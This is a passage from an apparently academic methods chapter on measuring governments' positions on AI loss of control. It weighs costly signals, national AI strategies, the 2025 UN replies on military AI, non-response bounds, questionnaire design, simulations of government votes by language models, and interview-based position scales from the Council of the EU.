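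CSET's 2023 brief on costly signals in AI applies all four mechanisms, with examples including testing facilities as a sunk cost, continuing verification of AI systems as an installment cost, and investment in more interpretable models as a reducible cost. For a study of governments' concern about losing control of AI, the most useful signals are probably budgets, laws, institutes and limits that a government accepts to its own disadvantage, though each of these can mislead.

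| Signal | Why an unconcerned government might send it | What would make it more convincing |
|---|---|---|
| Budget for AI safety | The money also supports local universities and companies. | The government cut something else to pay for it. |
| Binding law | It mostly burdens foreign companies. | The government passed it despite objections from its own AI industry. |
| Staffed institute | It brings prestige and access to new models. | Its staff work on loss of control, and their findings can delay a release. |
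| Limit on development | The country has no company able to reach the limit. | The limit stops a profitable project. |

Costly signals can also fail altogether. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that sunk costs would not work, because an aggressive state has even more to gain from seeming restrained than a restrained state does. The aggressive state would make the same sacrifice, wait until it was dominant and then attack. In the numerical example, the signal fails in a similar way when the value of a reputation for caution rises from 3 to 6. The unconcerned government then gains 1 by passing the law, so passing it no longer shows whether a government is concerned. Patell and Guest add that intentions can change when officials leave office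 or when a country becomes much more powerful, so even an honest signal may not stay true.

Patell and Guest write about military restraint, which is different from concern about losing control of AI. A government that fears losing control has its own reasons to act safely, and one that only pretends to fear it usually stands to gain less than world domination. A government might still pretend if it hoped to persuade its rivals to slow down while it caught up. Patell and Guest describe diplomatic statements as noisy evidence that still has some value, especially if officials stress the same goals consistently over a long period.

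### How Brookings sorted the signals in 34 plans

The Brookings researchers who read 34 national AI plans tried to separate sincere statements from insincere ones. In a follow-up article, Brookings' *Analyzing artificial intelligence plans in 34 countries*, they compare a national plan to a used-car dealer's sales pitch. A dealer who calls a car reliable but offers it far below its market value has accidentally hinted that something is wrong with it. One who calls it reliable but refuses to give a warranty has shown that the claim can't be trusted. They sort signals by whether they are true and whether the government sent them deliberately:

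| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Deliberate** | *Traditional:* a plan gives the correct amount of investment in AI for healthcare. | *Opportunistic:* a country promises AI for public services but intends it for warfare. |
| **Not deliberate** | *Inadvertent disclosure:* heavy planned spending on infrastructure reveals that a country thinks its infrastructure is poor. | *Mixed:* a country says it will use anonymised data but fails to do so. |

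The researchers identified five goals in the plans and sorted them into the four classes. They classed research and data as deliberate and true, and ethics and governance as inadvertent and true. They classed the use of AI in public services as false, deliberately so for democracies and inadvertently so for authoritarian countries. They concluded that improving citizens' lives was probably not the real motive for adopting AI.

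The article treats a goal's fit with a country's "contextual conditions" as evidence that the goal is truthful. It doesn't list these conditions or explain how closely a goal had to fit them, so readers cannot check the classification. Even with a full list, a poor fit would be weak evidence of insincerity, because the conditions show whether a goal will be hard to reach, not whether the government wants to reach it. A country with bad public services and little technical capacity may sincerely hope that AI will help, and that may be why it wrote a plan.

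The evidence for intention is also questionable. The researchers classed ethics as not deliberate because countries had not expressed it in their plans. Yet in the same article they quote France's plan, under which ethical considerations "must be fully factored into the development" of algorithms. Each classification also covers a goal across many countries, so it cannot show whether any one government meant a particular sentence.

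The idea of inadvertent disclosure is still useful because officials choose the wording of a strategy for the public, but write job advertisements and tenders to get work done. If a ministry never mentions loss of control in speeches but is hiring someone to test whether models resist being shut down, the advertisement is probably better evidence of its position than the speeches.

### Strategies written to persuade

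Other researchers study AI strategies as attempts to persuade, without asking whether they are true. In *Talking AI into Being* (2022), Bareis and Katzenbach examined AI policy documents, which they call "a hybrid of policy and discourse", from China, the United States, France and Germany. They found that the four governments made much the same argument, that AI is inevitable and will cause enormous disruption, so national leaders must step in and set a course. But the futures the governments described differed sharply, in line with their cultures, politics and economies.

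If nearly every government tells this story, the story is poor evidence of what any one of them believes. The parts that differ between governments are more informative. Bareis and Katzenbach also argue that governments help bring about the futures they describe by funding them heavily. This complicates the sincerity assumption, because a vision that began as rhetoric can become a real intention once ministries and companies depend on the funding.

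Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026), in *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, came closer to the people who write these documents. They analysed 22 strategies from 21 European countries, published between 2017 and 2020 and totalling 1,068 pages. One of them also took part in three committees that were drafting strategies over six months, and they interviewed three policy experts who had worked on several. They found three recurring narratives:

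- **Values:** the strategies describe "good AI" as human-centred, fair and transparent. Germany's, for example, presents AI as a support for workers.
- **Identity and familiarity:** they connect AI to national pride and everyday life. The Czech strategy recalls that a Czech writer coined the word "robot".
- **Fear and hope:** they pair warnings with promises to create urgency, and then assign responsibilities. Belgium's strategy promises more time for family and creativity, and warns that the country may fall behind.

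The interviews suggest that officials chose this language deliberately. One adviser said the aim was to create "something like a political mandate for action". Another recalled that in one country the president had "imposed the rhetoric". Bucher and colleagues avoid inferring the drafters' intentions from the texts alone or claiming that readers felt the emotions in question. Three interviews are also too few to show how most strategies were drafted.

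An official who was terrified of losing control of AI would also try to persuade people, so persuasive writing is not necessarily insincere. But it makes a document's tone a poor measure of concern. Much of the fear in these strategies is about falling behind other countries, and most of the rest is about unemployment, bias and privacy. Bucher and colleagues checked their reading with software that rates the emotional tone of words, and found that the strategies of Austria and Iceland had unusually large shares of negative sentences. A researcher who used those scores to measure concern about AI's dangers might be counting worries about having too little AI.

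A document's tone can also understate a government's concern. One adviser complained of media "hysteria" about AI, and Bucher and colleagues conclude that strategies were partly meant to calm it. A government trying to calm the public might write mildly about a risk its own experts considered serious.

### How much of a published policy governments carry out

If a government carries out an expensive promise, it probably meant it. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho measured how far the United States had carried out two of President Trump's executive orders on AI, from 2019 and 2020, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They identified 45 legal requirements and, from public information, could confirm that the government had met some of them, but fewer than 40%. They also checked up to 220 federal agencies for the inventories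 of AI uses that agencies had to publish. Nearly half had not published one, including some that were demonstrably using machine learning.

This result is striking because binding orders and laws should be among the most reliable official texts. Promises in an ordinary national AI strategy have no legal force, so governments may well carry out even fewer of them, although one American study is not enough to establish that.

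The result is much weaker evidence of insincerity. Agencies may have met some requirements without publishing anything, and Lawrence and colleagues mainly blame a lack of capacity in the federal bureaucracy. Trump also signed the second order about seven weeks before leaving office, so most of the work fell to the next administration. A broken promise therefore tells us less about whether a government was sincere than a burdensome promise that it kept.

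Researchers can learn more from a broken promise by comparing it with other promises in the same document. Suppose a government promises a fund for AI start-ups and a laboratory to test for loss of control, at similar cost and difficulty. If the fund opens within months and the laboratory still has no staff three years later, lack of capacity can't easily explain the difference, and the government probably cares more about start-ups than about testing for loss of control.

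### When private belief is beside the point

There is a good argument that sincerity should not matter to someone studying governments' positions. If a position is a public commitment, a government takes it by publishing the text, whatever its ministers privately think. The philosopher J. L. Austin similarly argued in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that a person who makes a promise without intending to keep it has acted in bad faith but has still promised.

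International law gives some support to judging a government's intentions by its public statements. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because its president and ministers had publicly said it would. The court inferred France's intention to be bound from those statements and the circumstances in which officials made them, without investigating what the officials privately believed.

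Public statements can themselves be costly signals. CSET counts governments' unilateral statements of AI policy as a way of tying hands, since a government that breaks its word may suffer politically. The line between words and costly signals is therefore less clear than the theory of cheap talk suggests. But how much a government suffers depends on whether anyone could tell that it had broken its word, and whether they would care. "We will ensure that AI is safe and trustworthy" is so vague that a government could hardly be caught breaking it. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit.

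The argument succeeds for some research questions and fails for others.

| Research question | Is the published text enough? |
|---|---|
| Has X publicly recognised loss of control as a risk? | Yes, if the text is authoritative and names the risk. |
| How has X's official position changed since 2023? | Yes, if the researcher compares texts of similar authority. |
| Can other governments hold X to what it said? | Partly. The wording must be specific enough for X to break it. |
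| Do X's ministers expect AI to escape human control? | No. This is a question about belief. |
| Would X accept slower growth to reduce the risk? | No. This requires evidence of a choice between the two. |
| Will X carry out its plan? | No. This also depends on money, staff and who wins the next election. |

Researchers go wrong when they establish a government's published position and then treat it as evidence of the government's preferences. A study might fairly report that 30 governments have publicly recognised the risk of losing control of AI. But to predict that those 30 would support a treaty limiting advanced AI, researchers would need to know how many had signed a declaration because it required nothing of them. Where governments vote, as they do in the Council of the European Union, their votes can help show this. Few governments have yet had to make a binding choice about loss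 of control, so researchers may have to ask them what they would give up to reduce the risk.

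## Putting questions to governments in writing

Elicitation means asking a government for its position, in writing or in an interview. Asking in writing is cheaper than interviewing, and the same question can go to every government at once. In 2025 the United Nations (UN) sent its members a question about military uses of AI. It was gathering material for a diplomatic discussion rather than data for researchers, but it published the replies in full. The replies show fairly well what a researcher gains by asking and which problems remain.

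### The UN's 2025 request on military AI

The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to seek states' views on the "opportunities and challenges" that military AI poses for international peace and security. It made the request in a resolution, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), which it adopted by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. The replies were to concentrate on subjects other than lethal autonomous weapons systems (weapons that can find and attack targets without human intervention), which states were already discussing elsewhere. On 12 February 2025 the UN's disarmament office sent all member and observer states a note verbale, a formal diplomatic letter, asking for their views. The Secretary-General's report, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), briefly summarizes states' views and includes an annex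 with the full text of every reply that arrived by 11 April.

By then 31 of the UN's 193 member states had replied, along with the European Union (EU). Nineteen of the 31 replies are dated the day of the deadline. Egypt sent the only reply from an African government, and so the only one from the 13 African countries whose strategies Iluobe and Selvan rated. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights also replied, but it is a human rights body and cannot commit African governments to anything.

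The United States did not reply by the deadline, although it was among the 22 states that the United Nations listed as original sponsors of the draft resolution in October 2024. A new president took office between the draft and the letter, which may explain this, but ten other original sponsors, including Brazil, Canada and Kenya, also missed the deadline. Even so, 11 of the 22 sponsors replied, compared with 20 of the other 171 members (about 12%). The annex therefore over-represents governments that already wanted to discuss the subject.

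The annex also omits governments that replied late. Australia (2025) dated its reply 7 August, two months after the Secretary-General's report, so someone who used only the annex would think Australia had not replied. According to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), the office keeps late replies in an online library.

### What asking settled, and what it left open

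Asking governments directly settled some matters that are hard to establish from a national AI strategy. Each government answered the same request, on a known date, and gave the reply as its own view. A researcher doesn't have to work out whether a consultant's report had official approval, or whether a later government had abandoned it by April 2025.

Attribution is still incomplete, because none of the 31 governments named the office that cleared its reply. Spain wrote almost entirely about its Ministry of Defence's policies, so its reply is weak evidence of what the ministry responsible for civilian AI thinks. A reply's content can also be older than its date. Singapore replied in 2025, but most of what it said about risk was a set of principles it had announced in 2021. Repeating them usefully confirmed that they still applied, but they were not a response to the AI systems of 2025. New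 Zealand asked for its answer to be read alongside one it had given a year earlier.

Governments also differed in how they treated the question. South Korea expressly limited its reply to areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. Mexico and Egypt wrote about those weapons at length, and Egypt argued that no meaningful discussion could leave them out. Counting mentions of autonomous weapons would therefore partly measure which governments had followed the instructions. Replies ranged from about one page for Iran to more than four for Pakistan, because an open question lets each government decide how much to write.

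The replies were also not independent of one another. The Netherlands and the EU used very similar sentences to warn of a mismatch "between military intentions and the analyses produced by AI-driven systems". Chile, Japan and South Korea wrote about human control over "actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear weapons, and Japan attributed the commitment to such control to the United States, Britain and France, which had made it in 2022. Each government is committed to what it sent, but shared passages do not show that several governments reached the same conclusion separately.

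Some governments may have worked out a position only because the UN asked for one. Persi Paoli and Afina's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025), a guide published by the UN's disarmament research institute, offers background information, considerations and suggested reading to help states formulate their national views. El Salvador put part of its reply under the heading "National position", but also wrote that Latin American and Caribbean countries needed to develop one. A position that a ministry drafts in eight weeks to meet a deadline is a public commitment, but it may not reliably indicate how the government would act, because other departments may never have considered it.

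Since every reply would be public, governments also wrote for one another. Argentina used its reply to record that it had dissociated itself from the Pact for the Future, a UN agreement that the resolution cites. Iran objected to the phrase "responsible application" of AI and proposed "peaceful application" instead. Ukraine condemned Russia's invasion, while Russia criticised Western states for promoting concepts that lacked general support. These governments were negotiating with one another and might have answered a confidential question differently.

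### Reading the replies for loss of control

The United Nations' summary lists growing autonomy and "loss of human control", particularly where force is used, among the concerns states raised. It doesn't identify the states or say how many there were. In their replies, governments used similar words for quite different dangers.

Ukraine warned that "excessive reliance on AI for decision-making could lead to losing human control" of critical military processes. The danger is that officers trust a system too much and stop making decisions themselves. The AI doesn't have to act against anyone's interests, and the officers could presumably still switch it off. This is at best a borderline case of loss of control, though a coder might well mark it as one.

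Norway used "loss of control" in two senses. It used "loss of control over updates" to describe how armed forces that buy commercial systems come to depend on their suppliers. Elsewhere it warned that "loss of meaningful human control" could be particularly harmful in systems that support combat, in a sentence that also mentioned undesired behaviour by the AI. It also wanted operators to be able to correct a system that behaves in an unintended way. The second sense is much closer to losing control of an AI system, though Norway did not suggest that a system might resist correction.

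El Salvador's warning about "loss or surrogacy of control" is hard to interpret in English because El Salvador wrote in Spanish and "surrogacy" is the UN translator's word. El Salvador insists in the rest of the passage that AI should never replace human reasoning, so it probably meant people handing decisions over to machines. English readers read nine of the 31 replies in translation, including those of China, France and Russia.

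Singapore and Greece didn't use the phrase "loss of control", but both raised closely related concerns. Singapore wanted developers and users to address "the risk of emergent AI behaviour", which usually means behaviour that nobody designed or expected. Greece worried that generative AI in military equipment might devise new solutions by itself and adapt to the battlefield as it learned. Greece called these capabilities "of paramount concern" and wanted strict limits on them. A keyword search for "loss of control" would count Norway's remark about updates but miss both replies.

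Indonesia wrote of "existential risks", a term that AI safety researchers often use for the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. Indonesia meant the danger of nuclear war, which it thought would increase if states built AI into nuclear command systems.

Russia's reply is the easiest to misclassify. It rejected the concept of "meaningful human control", saying that such notions have no legal bearing and politicise the discussion. But it also called human control over AI weapons an important limitation, and wanted a human operator "or an upper-level control system" to be able to deactivate them. A coder could record Russia as an opponent of human control because it rejected the term, or as a supporter because it wanted the weapons to be stoppable, although "an upper-level control system" seems to allow another machine to stop them.

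No government in the annex clearly described the risk of AI acting against human interests and escaping correction. This is weak evidence that they are unconcerned, because the UN had asked about military AI, and much of the debate on loss of control is about general-purpose systems that companies develop. Ukraine mentioned that it had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns of loss of control, but did not describe the risk itself. To infer a lack of concern from silence, a researcher has to assume that a government's answer to an open question covers all its concerns, just as with a national AI strategy.

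### The 2024 request on autonomous weapons

A year earlier the UN had asked its members a narrower question, about autonomous weapons and "the role of humans in the use of force". The Stop Killer Robots campaign's *New publication summarises State submissions to the UN Secretary-General's report* counts 58 replies, 49 from individual states and the rest from groups of states and international organisations. That is more than the 31 of 2025, though the figures are not strictly comparable because the 2025 count stops at the deadline. States had also been debating autonomous weapons for about ten years, so many ministries would have had a text ready.

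In its *Overview of Submissions UNSG report on autonomous weapons* (2024), the campaign Stop Killer Robots found that 36 of the 58 replies supported a standard of human control over autonomous weapons, and 35 clearly supported negotiating a binding treaty. These results were easier to interpret because the UN had asked a narrower question, directly about the human role. However, 36 out of 58 is not a share of countries, because the 58 include bodies such as the EU. The campaign also wants a treaty and coded the replies itself. The other 22 did not necessarily oppose human control, since the UN had not asked them to say yes or no. The campaign warns that its short summaries cannot replace the replies.

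A government that doesn't reply in writing may still be interested in the subject. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that 96 states took part in two days of UN consultations on autonomous weapons in May 2025, about twice as many as had replied in writing on that subject the year before. Sending a diplomat who already works in New York is probably easier than getting several ministries to agree on a text.

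Neither request dealt with civilian AI. According to Bruun and colleagues, UN members agreed in 2025 to set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its scientists can assess how likely loss of control is, but that would not show what governments think. Researchers who want governments' positions on civilian AI may therefore have to write to them directly.

### How much 31 replies reveal about 193 governments

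Suppose, as an invented example, that 24 of the 31 governments that replied had voiced a particular concern. That would be 77% of respondents, but it wouldn't show that about three quarters of all governments share the concern, because nobody knows what the other 162 would have written.

The simplest response is to calculate the extremes. If none of the 162 would have voiced the concern, the share among all members is 24 out of 193, or 12%. If all of them would have, it is 186 out of 193, or 96%. In general:

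lowest share = yes replies ÷ all governments

highest share = (yes replies + governments that did not reply) ÷ all governments

The economist Charles Manski popularised worst-case bounds like these. The gap between the bounds equals the share of governments that did not reply, here 84 percentage points, whatever the others answered. In the next table, the number of replies increases while the proportion of yes replies stays at 77%.

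| Replies | Yes replies | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 24 | 12% | 96% |
| 62 | 48 | 25% | 93% |
| 124 | 96 | 50% | 85% |
| 186 | 144 | 75% | 78% |

A researcher would need about 126 replies, four times as many as the UN received, to be certain that a majority of members would voice the concern.

The 31 governments were not a random sample. Each decided for itself whether to reply, and the original sponsors of the resolution were about four times as likely to do so as other members. The usual 95% confidence interval, about 63% to 92%, is valid only for a random sample, so it would give a false impression of precision here. Governments worried about military AI may also have been keener to answer, in which case 77% is too high.

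The bounds describe the share of governments that would have *voiced* the concern. The range for the share that *hold* it is even wider, with an upper limit of 100%, because the seven that did not mention it may hold it too. A closed question would have removed this part of the uncertainty, because those seven would have had to answer it.

The EU's reply could narrow the range a little. Nine of the 27 EU members also sent their own replies. If the EU had voiced the concern, counting its reply for the other 18 would raise the lower bound from 12% to 22%. The EU mostly recalled long-standing common positions, which it seems reasonable to attribute to all its members. But on a new subject, an EU statement may hide disagreement among members or the fact that some have no national view.

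A better way to narrow the range is to follow up with a small random sample of the governments that did not reply. Suppose a researcher picks 20 of the 162 at random and telephones their embassies until all 20 answer, and 10 of them share the concern. The best estimate for all 193 is then 24 plus half of 162, or 105 governments (54%). The 95% interval runs from roughly 37% to 72%, which is still wide but much narrower than 12% to 96%. The method fails if many of the 20 still refuse, so it is better to choose a sample small enough to pursue properly.

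For some purposes, which governments replied matters more than how many. The annex includes replies from four of the five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, Russia and Britain), but not from the United States. A researcher studying whether the leading AI powers could agree on limits would learn more from one American reply than from 50 replies from countries with no advanced AI industry.

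### A better questionnaire

The UN's open question suited its purpose, since diplomats wanted to hear whatever governments considered important. Someone who wants to compare positions on loss of control needs more specific questions, starting with a definition. For example:

*Loss of control means that AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer correct or stop them. It does not include deliberate misuse by people, excessive trust in AI advice, or dependence on a supplier.*

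The second sentence deals with the ambiguities in the Norwegian and Ukrainian replies. The definition should be sent in each recipient's working language, after officials from several countries have explained in their own words what they think it means. The questions could then be as follows.

| Subject | Question | Answers offered |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Does your government regard loss of control as a risk that requires action? | Yes / No / No position adopted / Under review |
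| Belief | How likely does your government consider loss of control within ten years? | Negligible / Low / Moderate / High / No assessment made / Assessment not public |
| Priority | Please rank these by the attention your government gives them: misuse, bias and other present harms, loss of control, concentration of power. | A ranking, with ties allowed |
| Policy | What measures has your government taken specifically against loss of control? | None / Planned / Funded / In force, with the name, date and responsible body |
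| Trade-off | Would your government support compulsory tests for loss of control if they delayed new AI models by six months? | Yes / Only if other leading countries did the same / No / No position adopted |
| Authority | Which office approved these answers, which departments agreed to them, and on what date? | Names and date |

Each question should also have space for a comment. Closed answers make governments' positions comparable, but officials sometimes have good reason to reject all the options, and a comment may show that they understood the question differently from how it was meant.

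Belief, priority and policy need separate questions because a government's answers to them can reasonably differ. A government might consider loss of control of AI unlikely and give it low priority, but still fund research on it because the consequences would be so serious. Another might be very worried but have no policy because it has no AI companies to regulate. A single question about "concern" would not distinguish these cases.

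"No position adopted" is probably the most important answer to include on the form. Without it, an official whose government has never discussed the subject must either leave the question blank, which looks like evasion, or invent a position. Most officials would find it easier to agree that a frightening risk requires action than to explain why it doesn't, so omitting the option would probably make governments seem more concerned than they are. A blank should count as non-response, not as "no".

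The trade-off question is about what a government would give up, which is rarely clear from published strategies. The answer "only if other leading countries did the same" helps separate what a government wants from what it thinks it can safely do alone. But the question is hypothetical, so a government can answer generously without giving anything up. The ranking may be more credible, since a government that wants to look cautious can't rank every risk above the others, although it could tie them all.

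Governments often argue about terms because a definition determines what a future agreement would cover. In the talks on autonomous weapons that Bruun and colleagues describe, China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal", while most states wanted to drop it because including it might exempt weapons that only injure people or damage objects. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Others, including Britain and Switzerland, thought that selecting a target already included identifying it, and that adding "identify" might make the scope too narrow. A government might refuse to answer a questionnaire because accepting its definition would weaken the government's position in later negotiations. The questionnaire can reduce this risk by stating that the definition is for this survey only and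 by inviting governments to attach their own.

Researchers can also test whether wording affects the answers by randomly sending each government one of two versions of the form, for example with loss of control first in the list of risks on one and last on the other. But with only 31 replies, a difference of less than about 35 percentage points between the two versions could easily be due to chance. Officials from friendly countries may also compare their forms and ask why they differ. It is usually more practical to test the wording beforehand on retired officials or diplomats from a few countries.

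The questionnaire directly addresses each of the six assumptions behind a claim based on documents, but every remedy requires a new assumption.

| Assumption when reading documents | What replaces it | New assumption |
|---|---|---|
| **Attribution:** the document speaks for the whole government. | The reply names the office that cleared it and the departments that agreed. | Those departments considered the answers and did not just sign them. |
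| **Representativeness:** the documents and countries studied stand for the rest. | Every government receives the form, and the researcher pursues a random sample of those that don't reply. | Governments that never answer resemble those that do. |
| **Currency:** the document still holds. | The reply has a date, and the researcher can ask again. | Nothing has changed since that date. |
| **Equivalence:** the same code means the same thing everywhere. | All governments answer one defined question in a tested translation. | Officials apply the definition, and the wording doesn't push them towards an answer. |
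| **Completeness:** what a document omits matters little to the government. | The form names the risk and offers "no position adopted". | The government did not invent a position for the reply. |
| **Sincerity:** the document states what the government believes and intends. | The government ranks risks, answers a trade-off question and lists measures that outsiders can check. | Officials answer candidly, even if the reply will be public. |

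Written questions help most with equivalence and completeness, because the researcher can ask whether "safe" covers loss of control and why a strategy doesn't mention it. They help least with sincerity. Asking in confidence may make officials more candid, but a confidential reply doesn't commit the government to anything in public, and other researchers can't check it. One compromise is to publish the answers on position and policy and keep those on belief confidential.

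A university researcher would probably receive fewer replies than the UN did. Working through an organisation whose questions ministries already answer, such as the OECD, and keeping the form to one page may help. A low response rate weakens claims about governments in general, but each reply is still good evidence about the government that sent it.

### Why a language model cannot answer for a government

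A language model will fill in such a questionnaire for all 193 governments in a few minutes. Researchers have tested related uses of models on votes, where they can compare the models' answers with how the governments or politicians voted.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, gave four models the texts of 5,555 resolutions that the UN General Assembly adopted without unanimity between 1946 and 2025. The models had to answer "support", "abstain" or "oppose" for each resolution, and they gave very different answers.

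| Model | Supported, all 5,555 resolutions | Supported, 2,104 resolutions that the United States opposed and China and Russia supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78% | 65% |
| DeepSeek | 38% | 36% |

Chupilkin then placed the models and the countries on a single scale, using a method that gives most weight to the resolutions that best separate one group of countries from another. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, Russia was closest to the three American models in the years since 2001, and France was closest to the Chinese model. The United States was farthest from all four models.

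A 2020 resolution on the right to food helps to explain this. The Assembly voted 187 to 2 for it, with the United States against, and all four models supported it. Most of the text is an uncontroversial condemnation of hunger, but it also contains provisions on trade, finance and technology transfer. Chupilkin suggests that the models tend to endorse the stated principle, while governments vote on the whole text with their own interests in mind. A model could easily make the same error with a resolution on keeping AI under human control, by inferring support from the principle and overlooking what a government would have to give up.

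Chupilkin told the models not to assume that they represented any country, so the experiment measured their default answers rather than their ability to role-play a government. It used one English prompt and one answer per resolution. Every resolution in the set had passed, and Mexico supported 93% of them, which makes the models' high support less surprising. The result is still a warning that a model with little knowledge of a government's view may fall back on its default tendency, which depends on which company's model is used.

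Studies that do assign a role give some further reason for caution. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) tested four models as General Assembly delegates in 5,602 votes from 1946 to 2012. The models differed in how closely they matched real delegates, and DeepSeek matched them least. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), researchers mainly asked models to vote as particular members, but also tested them with no role beyond that of a helpful assistant. With only the assistant role, two of the larger models approved all but 4 of 47 proposals.

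*Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which a model votes on failed resolutions as a named permanent member of the Security Council and researchers compare its votes with the real ones. If the country voted against and the model votes in favour, the score is +1. The opposite mistake scores −1, and mistakes that involve an abstention score +0.5 or −0.5. The total shows whether the model makes a country look too supportive or too hostile, but not how often the model is right. A model that made ten +1 mistakes and ten −1 mistakes would total zero, the same as one that made none.

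All the models in Chupilkin's study date from 2025, and newer ones may imitate governments better. But even an accurate imitation would not be a government's position, because no official has approved the answer and the government can't be held to it. The model also learned about the government largely from published texts, so its answer depends on the same assumptions as a reading of those texts, and the researcher may not know which texts it relied on. On loss of control, there are hardly any votes to check the answer against. A model can also give a confident answer for a government that has never discussed the matter, when the correct answer is "no position adopted".

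A model can still help test a draft questionnaire. If it answers the same question very differently after a small change of wording, or confuses loss of control with misuse, the question may be unclear to officials as well. The researcher can correct the question before sending the questionnaire.

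## Interviewing officials and comparing their answers with documents

In an interview, a researcher can ask an official what a phrase meant, why a strategy leaves something out, or where other governments stand. When a written reply is unclear, the researcher can do little except send another letter. But officials forget things, guess, and sometimes give their own opinion instead of their government's. The best evidence on how reliable their answers are comes from the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states negotiate and vote on EU laws. Researchers have measured governments' positions there using interviews, archived documents, votes, and videos of debates, and compared the results.

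### What votes leave out

The Council publishes its voting records, but *Public deliberations in the Council of the European Union* (Wratil and Hobolt, 2019) notes that 98% of votes are in favour of the proposal. *Interview-based datasets for quantitative research on the Council of the EU* (Bicchi and Arregui, 2025) describes a culture of consensus in which public disagreement is taboo. A vote in favour is therefore weak evidence of what a government wanted when the talks began.

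Votes can also group together governments that wanted opposite things. In October 2006 the Netherlands and Poland voted against the Council's agreement on an air quality law, and Sweden abstained. Häge (2014) explains in *Scaling policy preferences from negotiation position networks* that the Netherlands objected to a legal duty to meet standards beyond its control, while Sweden wanted stricter limits. Researchers commonly count abstentions and votes against together as opposition, which would put Sweden and the Netherlands on the same side. Similarly, a government that voted against a treaty on advanced AI might think it too strict or too weak.

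### A scale made of policy options

The largest collection of interviews about the Council is the Decision-making in the European Union (DEU) dataset. Its latest version covers 141 proposed laws from 1999 to 2019 and 363 issues on which governments disagreed. The researchers conducted 494 face-to-face interviews with politicians, diplomats and civil servants, and asked most of them about other governments as well as their own.

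The method has four steps:

1. The informant identifies the main points of disagreement in a proposed law.
2. The informant and the researcher build a scale for each one. The two most extreme positions score 0 and 100, and other options get scores in between.
3. The informant places each government on the scale, according to what it favoured soon after the European Commission introduced the proposal. They also place the Commission and the European Parliament.
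4. The informant scores the issue's salience for each of them, also from 0 to 100.

One scale for the air quality law concerned fine particles. A score of 0 meant non-binding targets, 50 meant a limit of 25 micrograms per cubic metre by 2010, 70 meant a limit of 20 by the same year, and 100 meant something more ambitious, such as 12. A score of 50 therefore meant that a government wanted a specific limit, not just that it was "moderately green".

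The distances between the scores are less certain than their order. Wasserfallen, Leuffen and colleagues used similar scales in *Analysing European Union decision-making during the Eurozone crisis with new data* (2018) and let other researchers decide whether to treat the scores as true distances or only as a ranking. Häge objects that DEU issues can be too narrow. If three disputes about testing, reporting and deadlines all come from one disagreement about how strict a law should be, treating them as separate makes the politics look more complicated than it is.

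### A scale for loss of control

A similar scale could measure governments' positions on loss of control, if there were a concrete proposal to disagree about. For example, if several governments were negotiating a rule on what companies must do before releasing a very capable AI model, the scale would cover what the rule should require about loss of control.

| Score | What the government wants the rule to require |
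|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about loss of control |
| 25 | Voluntary tests by the company |
| 50 | Compulsory tests by the company, which must send the results to a regulator |
| 75 | Compulsory tests by an independent body, with the company free to decide on release |
| 100 | Compulsory tests by an independent body, with a regulator able to block release |

A government at any of the five points on this scale could say "We will ensure that AI is safe and trustworthy," so an interviewer couldn't place a government from that statement and would have to ask which of the options it supported.

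The scale deliberately leaves out how likely loss of control is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* traces disagreement about the risk to different expectations of what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how people will use them. Many governments have probably never estimated the likelihood of loss of control, but a government in a negotiation has to say what it wants the text to require. However, a high score doesn't prove that a government is worried. It might want independent tests mainly because they would burden foreign companies.

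Suppose that three people who attended the talks place governments A, B and C on the scale. The last column shows the average of their salience scores.

| Government | Official from A | Official from B | Official from the secretariat | Salience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 50 | 75 | 30 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

The informants disagree about A's position. The majority answer is 75, meaning independent tests. The average is 67, which corresponds to none of the options. The DEU researchers use the answer they judge most reliable. Here that might be the answer from A's own official, who knows A's instructions, or from the secretariat's official, who has less reason to make A look good. A study should publish all three answers, because the disagreement shows how uncertain A's position is.

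Salience matters because A wants the strictest rule but cares least about getting it. The compromise model, a simple forecasting model, predicts the outcome by averaging governments' positions, weighted by power and salience. If the three governments are equally powerful and A is at 75, the prediction is (75 × 30 + 50 × 60 + 0 × 90) ÷ 180, or about 29. Without salience it would be about 42. Including salience therefore moves the predicted rule from close to compulsory testing to close to voluntary testing.

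### Checking informants against the archives

In *Comparison of expert judgements with each other* (2009), Robert Thomson, one of the DEU project's leaders, compares informants' judgements with Council documents and concludes that documents supplement interviews but cannot replace them. Much of what officials discuss in the Council's working groups is technical, and readers often cannot tell from the documents which points are politically important. In talks on AI, for example, a dispute about how to measure a model's computing power might be a technicality, or it might decide whether a country's leading company has to obey the rule. Informants could also explain when apparently separate points were parts of the same dispute, and documents gave no acceptable measure of salience.

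Many informants told the researchers of an unwritten rule against revealing other governments' positions. Many of them broke it because the project was scientific and the researchers promised to thank their institutions without naming them. Confidentiality can therefore produce information missing from public records, but it also prevents outsiders from checking that information with the same people.

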